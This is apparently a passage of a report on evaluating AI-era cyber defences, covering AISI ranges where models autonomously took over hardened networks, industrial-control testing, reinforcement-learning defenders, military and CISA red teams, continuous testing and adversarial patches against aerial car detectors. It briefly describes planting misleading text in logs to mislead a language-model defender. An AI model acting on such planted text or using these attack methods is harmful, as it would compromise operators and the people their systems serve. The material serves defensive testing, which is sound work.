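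In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to do so. A success is more informative than the April failure, because the agent had to get through both the IT and the industrial parts. But the overall rate does not show which part was harder. A 30% success rate could come from an agent that got through the IT sections in half its runs and then through the industrial part in 60% of those, or from one that got through the IT sections in only 30% of its runs and never failed afterward. A plant's industrial defences would not stop the second agent, so the plant would have to stop the attack in the office network.

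The April failure could have led to misleading headlines that industrial systems were safe from AI. Fernhollow could avoid the same mistake by starting some of the agent's runs in the office network and others in the control network, and reporting the two sets of results separately.

### A hardened network with no planted route

The designers of both early ranges built in a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy, a harder range, had no such route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models still got in on every run they completed.

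Zero Energy simulates the office and research network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it does not simulate a power company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

The range has three separately administered networks, one each for corporate staff, systems management and research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. The agents had no login for the network and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

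| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, less than the budget for the earlier ranges. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that in one run the model broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50, and that experts had spent five months building the range.

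How the agents worked probably matters more to defenders than the price. They formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI says it had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A defence that recognises only known techniques may miss an attack the agent has just worked out.

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, according to AISI results described by The Decoder, but it never solved Zero Energy. A high score on a weakly defended network was therefore a poor predictor of performance on a hardened one.

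Other tests show a less abrupt improvement between Sol and Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives company-run results for CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from end to end. Average success rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On another set of challenges, using real software and hardware, success on the hard ones rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top tier. Zero Energy's all-or-nothing objective may make the jump look sharper, because a run that almost succeeds counts as a failure. A range with no planted route also has no fixed list of steps to count as partial progress.

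AISI and the NCSC attached a long list of caveats to the result. Some of the test's conditions made the agents' job easier and others made it harder:

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| A router misconfiguration let the agents reach internal services without first taking over the outer machines | Easier than intended |
| No security staff monitored the range, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack | Easier |
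| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it didn't work well inside the simulation | Easier |
| The machines' software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
| AISI disabled the models' safeguards against misuse | Shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them |
| The agents had no internet access | Probably harder |
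| The network had no real users and no clutter of old systems | Probably harder, with nobody to trick and fewer forgotten machines |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Unclear, since most companies use them and they bring both defences and weaknesses |
| AISI could have used a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide | Results could improve |
| The objective was a single administrator credential | Narrower than stealing research or stopping a business |

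AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It has so far tested only OpenAI's models on the range and expects to test those of other companies.

Of these, the router error makes it hardest to judge whether the network was secure. It turned the test into an unplanned assumed-breach exercise, although the agents still had no credentials. The result is therefore good evidence of what these models can do from inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they could get into one. The next version will test starting positions inside and outside the network separately and have stronger network isolation.

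The lack of human defenders matters even more. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough that a competent security team might notice something. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but software that blocks an action on one machine does not replace an analyst who notices a pattern across several machines and disconnects them. A real attacker would have to avoid that analyst or finish before she reacted.

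Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, makes a similar distinction in a companion NCSC post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He writes that the results are not proof "that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

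But Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. This is plausible because many real networks are worse protected than Zero Energy, as Infosecurity Magazine points out, and have no round-the-clock security team.

The caveat about safeguards may not apply for long. According to Help Net Security, Haigh estimates that open-weight models with similar cyber abilities will probably appear during 2027. Whoever runs such a model can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't cut off their access.

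Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Fernhollow could do that for its office computers, but a controller may have to wait weeks for a planned outage. The plant would depend more on his other advice, which is to remove unnecessary connections, watch continuously for intruders, and be able to isolate a compromised system while keeping critical services running.

### Attacks on industrial equipment

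Zero Energy has no pumps or breakers, so it can't show whether an agent could operate them. Other studies come closer to testing this, but their evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from companies that sell security services.

PNNL tested ALOHA, a tool that uses AI to reproduce cyberattacks, on a simulated water plant. It worked through an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, or less than two minutes per step. At that pace, an attacker would have completed about 19 steps in the 35 minutes that Fernhollow's supervisor took to switch the dosing to manual. The step count isn't comparable with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, because teams may count steps differently.

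ALOHA's result is good evidence that AI can save red teams labour when they emulate a known adversary. It is weaker evidence that AI could break into an unfamiliar plant on its own, because ALOHA reproduced a documented attack, while the agents in Zero Energy had to devise new ones.

In a company-run study, the US contractor Booz Allen had an AI attacker pursue eight objectives on an industrial testbed, and the attacker achieved all eight. A person had to approve any action that would have a physical effect. This rule is sensible for equipment that can break, and Fernhollow should probably adopt it.

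Human approval also affects how to interpret the result. It changes only the timing if the approver grants every request, but rejecting a bad command prevents a mistake that a fully autonomous attacker would have made and gives the agent a chance to think of a better command. A report on such a test should therefore state how many requests the approver refused and how long the agent waited for answers. If the agent achieves every objective, the test hasn't reached the limit of its ability, so the score doesn't measure how much harder to attack the plant would have to be to stop it.

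An experiment by Forescout, which sells security products for industrial and other devices, suggests that using AI against an industrial controller can still be expensive. One likely reason is that controllers are more obscure than Windows machines, so a model has less public material to learn from.

The high cost of developing an attack protects a plant only if the attacker has to pay it repeatedly. If Fernhollow's forty controllers were all the same model, the attacker would pay for the research once and then reuse it on every pumping station. If the controllers came from four manufacturers, the research might cost nearly four times as much, but Fernhollow's engineers would have to maintain four product lines. A Forescout-style experiment on one device can show the cost of the first attack, but not whether the added protection is worth the extra maintenance.

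Frenos, which sells automated security assessments for industrial networks, studied AI-generated attack plans without executing them. This approach is safe and fairly cheap, and it could help planners choose scenarios. But a plan that looks convincing can fail at any step. If a plan has eight steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 43% chance (0.9⁸). Expert reviewers could easily find every step reasonable and approve a plan that is more likely to fail than succeed. Executing an attack also shows how the industrial process reacts. For example, a pump might trip before the tank can overflow.

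Fernhollow could use the two kinds of test in sequence. An agent would write fifty attack plans from a description of the network, engineers would discard the physically impossible ones, and another agent would execute the best five on the testbed, with a person approving each command to the pumps. The final report would list planned and executed attacks in separate columns. The U.S. Department of Energy's Stormbreaker testbed could help establish whether a model's success depended on its tools.

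### Training a defender by simulation

Besides raising alarms, automated defenders must choose whether to investigate a machine, disconnect it, or wipe and rebuild it. Each of these actions may interrupt somebody's work.

The best-known contests for AI defenders are the CAGE challenges, which a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US began in 2021. Entrants train an agent in CybORG, a network simulator that Australian defence scientists first developed. In each turn, an attacking program makes a move and the defending agent responds. Most entrants use reinforcement learning, which is also used in adaptive stress testing to search for rare failures, but here the defender receives the reward.

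In the second challenge, the defender can only lose points, so the best possible score is zero. The defender loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary user's machine that the attacker fully controls, and 1 point per turn for each important server. If the attacker disrupts the operational server, which keeps a factory running, the defender loses 10 points per turn. The defender also loses 1 point for restoring a machine from a clean copy, because this interrupts the people who use it.

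These numbers largely determine what the agent learns. The defender loses 0.1 points for each turn a user machine is compromised, so it takes ten turns to recover the penalty for restoring one, unless the attacker would have used the machine to reach something more valuable. An agent may learn to tolerate an intruder on a receptionist's laptop for a while. That could be sensible in a factory but reckless at a plant where the laptop can open the SCADA software. Before Fernhollow trained a defender, its engineers would have to agree how heavily to penalise a cut-off pumping station compared with a stolen password.

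In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to protect a simulated network of 13 machines from two attackers, one that knew the network's layout and one that had to explore it. The agent reliably defended the network against both. But it was tested against the same attackers it had trained against, so the result doesn't show how it would cope with other attackers.

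### Attackers that the defender has never met

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, tested several agents they had built for the second CAGE challenge, including the one that took second place. Every agent did worse when the network was changed, and how much worse depended on the change. The agents also did worse against an attack strategy they hadn't trained on than against familiar ones, even though the new strategy was less efficient.

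This result is troubling for anyone planning to buy an automated defender. A human analyst would usually find a clumsy attacker easier to deal with, but the agents had probably learned responses that suited the habits of the two attackers they knew, so a weaker attacker with different habits could still do more damage. A vendor's demonstration against a strong but familiar attacker would not reveal this problem.

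Language models might generalise better than agents trained by reinforcement learning, because they have learned about security from much more varied material. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested teams that combined the two in the fourth CAGE challenge, where several agents share the defence of a network. They found strengths and weaknesses in both kinds of agent. A mixed team makes some sense, since the reinforcement learning agent can respond quickly to routine attacks while the language model explains unusual ones to the staff.

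All of this took place in a simulator with few available actions and scripted attackers. The Astra models invented techniques during their attacks, so a defender trained in CybORG would almost certainly face an unfamiliar attacker. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no real-time incident response, so its results don't show how an AI defender would do against Astra.

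Fernhollow could run a modest version of the missing test by keeping one attacker out of training. Suppose it trains a defending agent against an attacker that goes straight for the SCADA server and another that explores first. It then tests the agent against a third that enters through a vendor's account. For comparison, it runs the same attacks against a simple set of fixed rules. The table gives invented figures for the share of customers' demand that the testbed meets during each attack.

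| Defender | Familiar attackers | Unfamiliar attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 95% | 70% |
| Fixed rules | 84% | 84% |

If Fernhollow tested only with familiar attackers, it would buy the agent. But if *q* is the share of real attacks that resemble the familiar ones, the agent keeps an average of 95*q* + 70(1 − *q*) per cent of service, which beats the fixed rules only when *q* is above 56%. Fernhollow doesn't know *q*, so it could reasonably let the agent handle office computers, where mistakes are easy to undo, and leave the pumping stations to the fixed rules and the operators.

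The utility also needs to test the agent for long periods without any attack. An agent that wrongly disconnects a pumping station once every 1,000 hours would do so almost nine times a year, and those interruptions might deprive customers of more water than a rare intruder would. Contest scores account for some of this disruption through the penalty for restoring machines, but traffic in a simulator is much more regular than traffic in a real control room on the morning after a storm.

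A clever red team would also attack the defender. It could imitate an intrusion at one station after another until the agent had disconnected all twelve, stopping the water without touching a controller. If the agent is a language model, the red team could also plant misleading text in the logs it reads. Fernhollow could limit the damage by requiring a person's approval before the agent disconnects more than one station an hour. The red team could then test whether an attacker could exploit that limit by starting at two stations at once.

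## Red teams on live networks, periodic and continuous

An attack on a live network is better evidence of how the defence performs than an attack on a cyber range, because a live network has years of accumulated clutter and real defenders, who may be tired on a night shift. The drawback is that testers have to stop before they do any damage, which is much less of a concern on a range.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government programmes for Congress, reviews early tests of military systems, from 2012 to 2017. Testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one test the intrusion detector registered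 the attack, but it always showed red, so its operators had learned to ignore it.

Programmes did not always fix the vulnerabilities that assessments found. GAO found that one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment.

These are striking examples from individual tests, not averages, and they describe systems from before the current wave of AI. More recent figures come from the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, 2 partly survivable and 4 not survivable. The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had judged 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable. The rise to 50% is encouraging, but with only 12 systems, two fewer survivable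 verdicts would have lowered the rate to 33%.

### US military networks since 2020

Weapon tests mostly examine one system at a time, whereas DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress ordered in fiscal 2003, covers the networks that military headquarters use every day. The program pays for red teams to attack these networks, mostly during large exercises, and for assessors to record how the attacks affect the headquarters' missions. Many of these headquarters are combatant commands, each of which runs US operations in one region or field, such as the Pacific or transport.

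The detailed results are classified, but DOT&E publishes summaries. Its *FY20 Cybersecurity* concluded that critical missions were still at high risk of disruption. The table compares DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 and 2023 and its summaries for the next two years.

| Fiscal year | Getting in | Once inside | Effects that exercises allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Red teams routinely breached perimeters | At two or more commands, they got no further even when given access | Seldom realistic |
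| 2023 | Perimeters held at most commands and services | Red teams generally succeeded, though defenders stopped more attacks than before | More realistic at several commands |
| 2024 | Harder on many networks than in earlier years | Red teams could reach critical systems, given enough time and resources | Usually limited, to protect other training |
| 2025 | Harder | Access was harder to keep | Controlled and low-impact |

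The trend looks good for the defenders, and part of the improvement is probably real. DOT&E credits new tools that detect malicious activity inside networks and partly automate the response, although the military had not installed them everywhere. But the red teams were also losing experienced staff over the same years, which would make any network harder for them to enter. The public summaries contain no success rates, so readers can't tell the two explanations apart. To separate them, each year's red team could also attack an unchanged copy of an old network, where worse results over time would mean that the attackers had become weaker.

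The 2022 null result at the hardened headquarters is more convincing because it came from an assumed-breach test, in which the red teams started with access and the inner defences still kept them from moving. The result doesn't extend to the rest of the military. A year later, DOT&E found more room for improvement in the subordinate organisations that the commands rely on, and some local defenders had much better training and equipment than others.

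Red teams usually have one or two weeks in an exercise, but a patient intruder may take months. DOT&E therefore also runs what it calls persistent cyber operations, in which red teams stay on a network for much longer, look for subtle weaknesses and pass their access to the team attacking in the exercise. One such operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams across several regions. DOT&E ran six campaigns in fiscal 2025, and it describes teams using access gained at commands around the world to attack targets in other regions.

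If a team has a 5% chance of finding a way in during any given week, and the weeks are independent, it will succeed in about 10% of two-week exercises and 74% of 26-week exercises (1 − 0.95²⁶). A network that looks secure in most short exercises could therefore be breached in most long ones.

In fiscal 2025, Navy ships reported more incidents during red-team attacks than they had before. DOT&E attributes this to specialist defenders embedded with the crews and to the response plans these defenders send out before each assessment. The ships were therefore better prepared than they might be on an ordinary day, though the plans may well remain useful afterward. DOT&E also found continuing problems in how ships reported and classified incidents, which can make detecting an intrusion less useful to the fleet.

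The programme has led to some large changes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a red team found settings in the Pentagon's hurriedly installed remote-working system that could have let an intruder into unclassified command networks, and the department issued instructions to fix them. Another assessment found serious weaknesses in the regional security equipment on the military's secret network. According to DOT&E, the findings contributed to a decision to shut down the equipment already in use and delay further installations until fiscal 2023.

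DOT&E observed in fiscal 2023 that commands "almost always" do better at their next assessment. This is good evidence that they act on what they learn, though some of the gain could come from recognising attacks they have seen before. More recently, the programme has expanded purple teaming, in which a red team exposes a weakness, the network's owners fix it almost immediately, and both sides check the fix during the same event. This speeds up repairs, but because the defenders know they are taking part, it provides little evidence of whether they would notice a real intruder.

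Exercise planners have been reluctant to let red teams degrade networks, because a headquarters that loses its communications early in an exercise can't practise anything else. After 49 assessments in fiscal 2022, DOT&E still had only limited data on whether forces could keep a mission going under an advanced cyberattack. Major exercises in fiscal 2024 also seldom tested backup plans in full, so a command could have a plan for working without its main network and not know whether it would work.

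The programme has so far done more to prepare for attacks on AI than to carry them out. In fiscal 2023 it began tabletop exercises on one proposed AI technology and arranged a permanent range for testing models. Two years later it was still developing methods and tools, and several organisations wanted help assessing AI in fiscal 2026. The public summaries don't report how any AI system performed against a red team, so the improvement in the table is evidence about network defences in general, not AI.

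### Three civilian networks

CISA also runs red teams against government agencies and infrastructure operators. Its public reports describe the attack paths in enough detail for readers to see where the defence failed.

*CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) describes an assessment of a large infrastructure operator with several sites. The red team got in through phishing emails and moved between sites until it reached machines next to the operator's sensitive business systems. A multifactor authentication prompt kept it out of one of those systems, and it ran out of time before it could attack another. The defenders noticed nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response. CISA considered the operator's security mature in other respects.

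In 2023 CISA's red team attacked a federal agency without warning its defenders. *CISA Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization Highlights the Necessity of Defense-in-Depth* (2024) reports that the team took over one part of the network through an unpatched web server, but had no passwords for the Windows part. It got into the Windows part by phishing, found unprotected administrator passwords, and took control of the whole Windows network. It also reached a partner organisation. The defenders did not notice the attack for about five months.

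The red team told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server soon after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. In a second phase, the team worked with the defenders to improve their detection.

At another infrastructure operator, the red team got in through a hidden control program that an earlier security tester had left on a server. The operator's staff found signs of the intrusion but didn't act on them quickly enough, and the team took over the internal network and several sensitive business systems. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), CISA's report on the assessment, adds that the operator's leaders had given low priority to a vulnerability their own security staff had found. To avoid leaving a similar way in, Fernhollow's rules of engagement should require the red team to remove everything it installs and someone else to check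 that it has.

CISA published these cases for their lessons, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attacks succeed. In these cases, human defenders failed in three ways: they didn't see the attack, they saw it but reacted slowly, or they knew about a weakness and didn't fix it. An AI detector could help with the first failure, but it would do little about the other two unless somebody acted on its alarms.

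### Where a test of live equipment stops

The CISA reports cover access to computers and business data. At a water or power company, the red team would next have to enter the network that controls the physical process, but live tests usually end at that boundary.

Even a basic probe can do damage on a live control network. Testers often begin by scanning, which means sending a message to every address on a network to see which machines respond. Office computers handle this easily, but an old controller may have been designed to exchange only a few kinds of message with a few known machines, and an unexpected message can make it freeze. A flood of probes can also delay the readings and commands that a control loop needs on time. GAO found that scanning some weapon systems had shut down parts of them, and that one team had to stop its test because of safety concerns.

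*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected to the SCADA system. The system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Rules of engagement therefore tend to name a boundary, such as the server that passes data from the plant to the office. The team may try to reach the boundary but not go beyond it. There are four common ways to learn something about the far side:

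- *Passive observation.* The red team receives a copy of the network traffic and sends nothing itself. At Fernhollow, it might discover that the controllers accept commands without checking who sent them. It can't confirm what a particular controller would do with a false one.
- *Spare equipment.* The team attacks a spare controller on a workbench and can crash it as often as it likes. But the spare must have the same software and settings as the installed ones, which may have changed several times since somebody last updated the spare.
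- *Maintenance windows.* When a pumping station is out of service, engineers can disconnect it from the rest of the plant and let the team attack it while a crew stands by. The results come from real installed equipment. Still, the window may last only a few hours, and the crew must check everything before customers depend on the station again.
- *Access without effect.* The team logs in to a SCADA workstation, records the screen and leaves without touching a control. An engineer then works out what an intruder could have done from there. This can prove that the workstation is exposed, but it doesn't test the safety system or the operators' response.

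A utility can combine these results with those of an attack on a testbed, as long as the testbed attack starts with access that the live red team gained. Suppose Fernhollow's red team reaches a live workstation with an account that can only view readings. On the testbed, another team starts with an engineer's account and overflows a tank. Nobody has shown how an intruder gets from the viewing account to the engineer's account, which may be the hardest step, so the two results don't establish a complete route from the internet to a flooded street.

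The military uses similar substitutes. DOT&E has paid for a detailed virtual copy of some older systems in the US nuclear command network, because the real network can't always support operations and tests at the same time. In 2020 it also planned a pilot test at US Southern Command of the point where control systems meet office IT, using a Sandia emulator to test the controls.

The limitations DOT&E found in fiscal 2025 included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. A test report should list these exclusions next to its results, because attackers are not bound by them.

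### Continuous red teaming and why AI needs it

Even a thorough test covers the network only as it was during the week of the test. This is a particular problem for AI systems, which can change after approval without anyone replacing a machine.

In the earlier example, Fernhollow's anomaly detector raised an alarm when its error exceeded 0.0025. In March the red team falsifies the level reading by 60 centimetres. The error is 0.0037, the alarm sounds, and the detector passes. By June the operators are tired of false alarms, so an engineer doubles the threshold to 0.0050. The attack that failed in March would now succeed, although the model, the sensors and the red team's report have not changed.

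Retraining can have a similar effect, as can a new pump that changes normal readings. The operator assistant may change even more. Its vendor could replace the underlying language model overnight, and Fernhollow's staff might give it access to another folder of documents, any of which could contain planted instructions. Attackers' models also improve, so a defence that stays the same can become weaker relative to its attackers.

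The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended a move to continuous testing and threat assessment in place of testing built around the purchase of a system. Continuous red teaming is one way to do this. In DOT&E's persistent operations, people spend months inside a network, but a continuous programme may consist of many short runs, most of them automated, in five steps:

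1. **Trigger.** Something starts a test. It might be the calendar, a retrained model, a new threshold, a change to the network, or news of a new attack method. Fernhollow would have to link the test to its change records, or an engineer could alter the threshold without triggering anything.
2. **Automated attack.** A program first repeats attacks from earlier tests to check that old holes are still closed. It then tries variations and, if the budget allows, searches for new routes. At Fernhollow this happens on the testbed, with the same model, threshold and settings as the live detector.
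3. **Triage.** Someone checks whether each finding is real, merges duplicates, looks for protections that the program missed, and decides what matters most. A second program can help, but a person who knows the plant needs to judge the serious cases.
4. **Repair.** Each accepted finding gets an owner and a deadline. If the repair has to wait for a planned outage, the owner also arranges a temporary protection, such as an extra manual check of the tank.
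5. **Retest.** Besides repeating the attack with variations, the program runs the system without an attack, because a lower threshold might stop the attack and bring back the false alarms that caused the engineer to raise it.

A company that does only the first two steps has a machine for producing lists of problems.

### AISI's attack on its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several AI models to attack a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy was separate from the working platform and had no real users or data, but it had the same defences, and AISI says the findings applied equally to both.

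The test assumed a breach. The attacker began with the access of an ordinary researcher on one virtual machine and tried to gain more privileges, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI compared three methods:

| Method | What the AI did | How useful the results were |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code review | Read the platform's code and reported possible flaws | Most reports rated high or critical, but many were exaggerated or could not be exploited |
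| Autonomous attack | Worked alone on the staging platform toward a set goal | Found a serious and non-obvious flaw |
| Attack with a human guide | Proposed actions, which a security researcher approved one at a time | Found the same flaw |

The flaw was in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth.

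Those prices exclude staff time. Source-code review looked cheapest because it needed almost no preparation, but it took the most staff time overall. Experienced engineers had to work out which alarming reports were real, which described deliberate design choices, and which concerned flaws that another part of the system already prevented. If an engineer costs £500 a day, two days of this work would cost as much as all the tokens.

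Detection results were also mixed. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging platform. AISI doesn't report how long detection took, so it isn't clear whether a defender who saw those alerts could have stopped the five-step attack before it finished.

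AISI fixed the serious flaws it found, including the one behind the five-step attack. The exercise is good evidence that AI can find important weaknesses in a well-run cloud system at a low token cost. It is much weaker evidence for plants, because a staging copy of a cloud platform can run the same software as the original, but Fernhollow can't duplicate its treatment works in code. AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models improve. For now it is a single periodic test that could become part of a continuous programme.

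### Automated attack against automated defence

The US military has started to test AI tools for attackers together with AI tools for defenders. In October 2024, the assessment programme took part in an event at the Navy's Crane research centre that paired the two, with the aim of improving the military's ability to evaluate the cybersecurity of AI systems. DOT&E reports no scores from the event, so its account doesn't show which side did better. DOT&E had also begun looking in fiscal 2023 for tools to automate some of its red teams' work.

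Companies make much bolder claims. In a press release, Armadin (2026), which sells automated attacks, describes a three-day test of an unnamed "globally critical institution" with TENEX.ai, which sells automated defence. Armadin says 26,000 agents, starting without credentials or source code, took 17 million offensive actions and produced 238 findings and 38 confirmed attack paths. TENEX says it processed all 101,169 alerts and reconstructed every path, and that this would have taken human analysts about 2,400 hours.

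If the figures are right, the test was very large, and people alone could hardly have kept up with it. But the number of actions mostly measures effort, since a million repeats of the same failed attempt count as a million actions. The release also omits how soon the defenders noticed the attack, how many of the 38 paths they blocked, and how many weaknesses the institution has repaired. Being able to reconstruct an attack afterwards is useful, but it doesn't prevent the damage.

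The 101,169 alerts average 425 per finding. That may be manageable for three days with two specialist companies present. Fernhollow would need to know whether it could still manage the alerts in the fourth month, with its only security analyst on holiday.

### How much does frequent testing help?

The best argument for continuous testing is that it finds weaknesses sooner. If a flaw appears at a random moment and Fernhollow tests once a year, the next test is six months away on average. With monthly tests, it is two weeks away. The flaw then remains until somebody repairs it. If repairs take three months, switching from annual to monthly tests reduces the average exposure from nine months to three and a half. Daily tests would reduce it only to just over three months, so once tests are monthly, faster repairs would help more than more frequent tests.

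This calculation assumes that the automated test can find every flaw. Suppose instead that it can find only 30% of them and that a yearly test by people finds all the rest, which is a generous assumption. Average exposure is then about 7.4 months (0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 9), compared with nine months for yearly testing alone and 3.5 months if the automated test could find every flaw.

A tool that has to be safe, repeatable and easy to score will probably run a narrow range of tests. It can test a known attack on a detector every night, but it may never phone an operator or detect that a contractor has propped open a gate. DOT&E sent teams on nine missions in fiscal 2025 to test physical security, and they found weaknesses at several facilities that would have let an intruder get into the networks. When the same tests are repeated, results can also improve over time just because staff learn to fix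 whatever the tool checks. A human team with a new objective each year would partly correct for this.

Frequent attacks can also wear out the defenders. If the tool triggers twenty alerts every night, analysts may start to assume that any strange activity is the tool and overlook a real intruder. Telling them which alerts are tests would save them time, but the attacks would no longer test whether they respond. Fernhollow could run most automated attacks on the testbed and reserve a few unannounced ones for the live office network.

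If a tool produces twelve valid findings a month and the team can fix only eight, 48 will be open after a year. The team might be better off testing less often for a while. Repairs can be slow even after a known breach. In CISA's federal case, the tested agency took more than two weeks to patch a server that it knew a red team had broken into. A useful report would give the number of serious findings still open and the age of the oldest, because the number of tests completed will rise whether or not the network gets safer.

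Frequent testing on live industrial equipment adds risk. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping a pump, a yearly test is fairly safe, but daily tests have a 31% chance of stopping a pump at least once in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). A risk per run that management would accept for an annual exercise can therefore be unacceptable when tests are frequent.

A mixture of automated and human testing would probably suit a plant like Fernhollow. Every change to the detector or the assistant would trigger automated attacks on copies. Human testers would attack the live office network once a year, stopping at the boundary of the control network. They would also use maintenance windows to check that the copies still match the installed equipment. If too many serious findings remained unrepaired, the money for the next round of attacks would go to the engineers instead.

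## Tests of AI-enabled drones, vehicles and weapons

An attacker has to alter data inside a network to deceive Fernhollow's anomaly detector, but can deceive a drone's recognition model by changing the scene in front of the drone's camera. Most experiments use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that researchers optimise until a model misjudges the object the patch is on or near. This evasion attack needs no access to the drone. But the patch must still work once printed, in sunlight, at a distance and when the camera moves, and a test on stored images may include none of these conditions.

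### Patches seen from above

Much of the outdoor evidence still comes from early studies. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) placed patches on large military assets in drone surveillance images. A patch covering only a small part of an object could hide all of it from a detector.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) then tested printed patches outdoors with three cars. The patches were placed on the car's roof or on the ground around it. Woo and Lee (2026) reuse those results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* and give the camera heights as about 40 metres over a side street and 60 metres over a car park. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 model that scores how likely each possible object is to be real. The table shows the average score with the patch as a percentage of the score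 without it, so a low number means a strong attack.

| Site and car | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Patches around the car, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | 25% | 26% | 34% | 43% |
| Street, white | 29% | 20% | 29% | 75% |
| Car park, grey | 51% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Car park, white | 75% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
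| Car park, blue | Not tested | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |

A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the threshold at which the detector reports one. With a normal score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, the weakest attack in the table would lower the score to about 0.67, and the detector would still report the car. The strongest would lower it to 0.18, and the detector would miss the car.

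The roof patch on the white car worked much worse over the car park than over the street. The extra height may be the reason, but the site and the printed pattern changed too. The blue car's low score is also hard to interpret, because the researchers filmed it only in shade and the detector's confidence scores for it were lower even before they added the patch. They couldn't test every combination, partly because of the cost of aviation approval and staff. They filmed the patched cars for 5,783 frames, which is less than four minutes of video at 25 frames a second.

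The outdoor tests also had no control patch. On stored images, a random pattern on the roof cut the score by 29%, compared with 71% for the optimised one. Some of the outdoor effect may therefore come from covering much of the roof with paper.

Woo and Lee's study adds tests on stored images, in which patches around the car cut the score by 86% and a roof patch cut it by 73%. In the outdoor tests, the roof patch had the larger effect. Woo and Lee offer the plausible explanation that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while the effect of patches on the ground depends on exact placement and viewpoint.

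However, the reversal depends on the measure. Woo and Lee also report average precision, which combines how many of the real cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The roof patch reduced it from 56% to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for patches around the car, so by this measure the roof patch was already the slightly stronger attack on stored images. The two measures also give different results on whether simulated rain, fog and snow help when optimising a patch. Woo and Lee conclude from the score that they don't, but average precision fell further with the weather effects for all three placements they tried. A red team should therefore choose its measure before the test, preferably one close to the mission, such as how many vehicles a drone misses on a flight.

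### Which effects shrink in the real world

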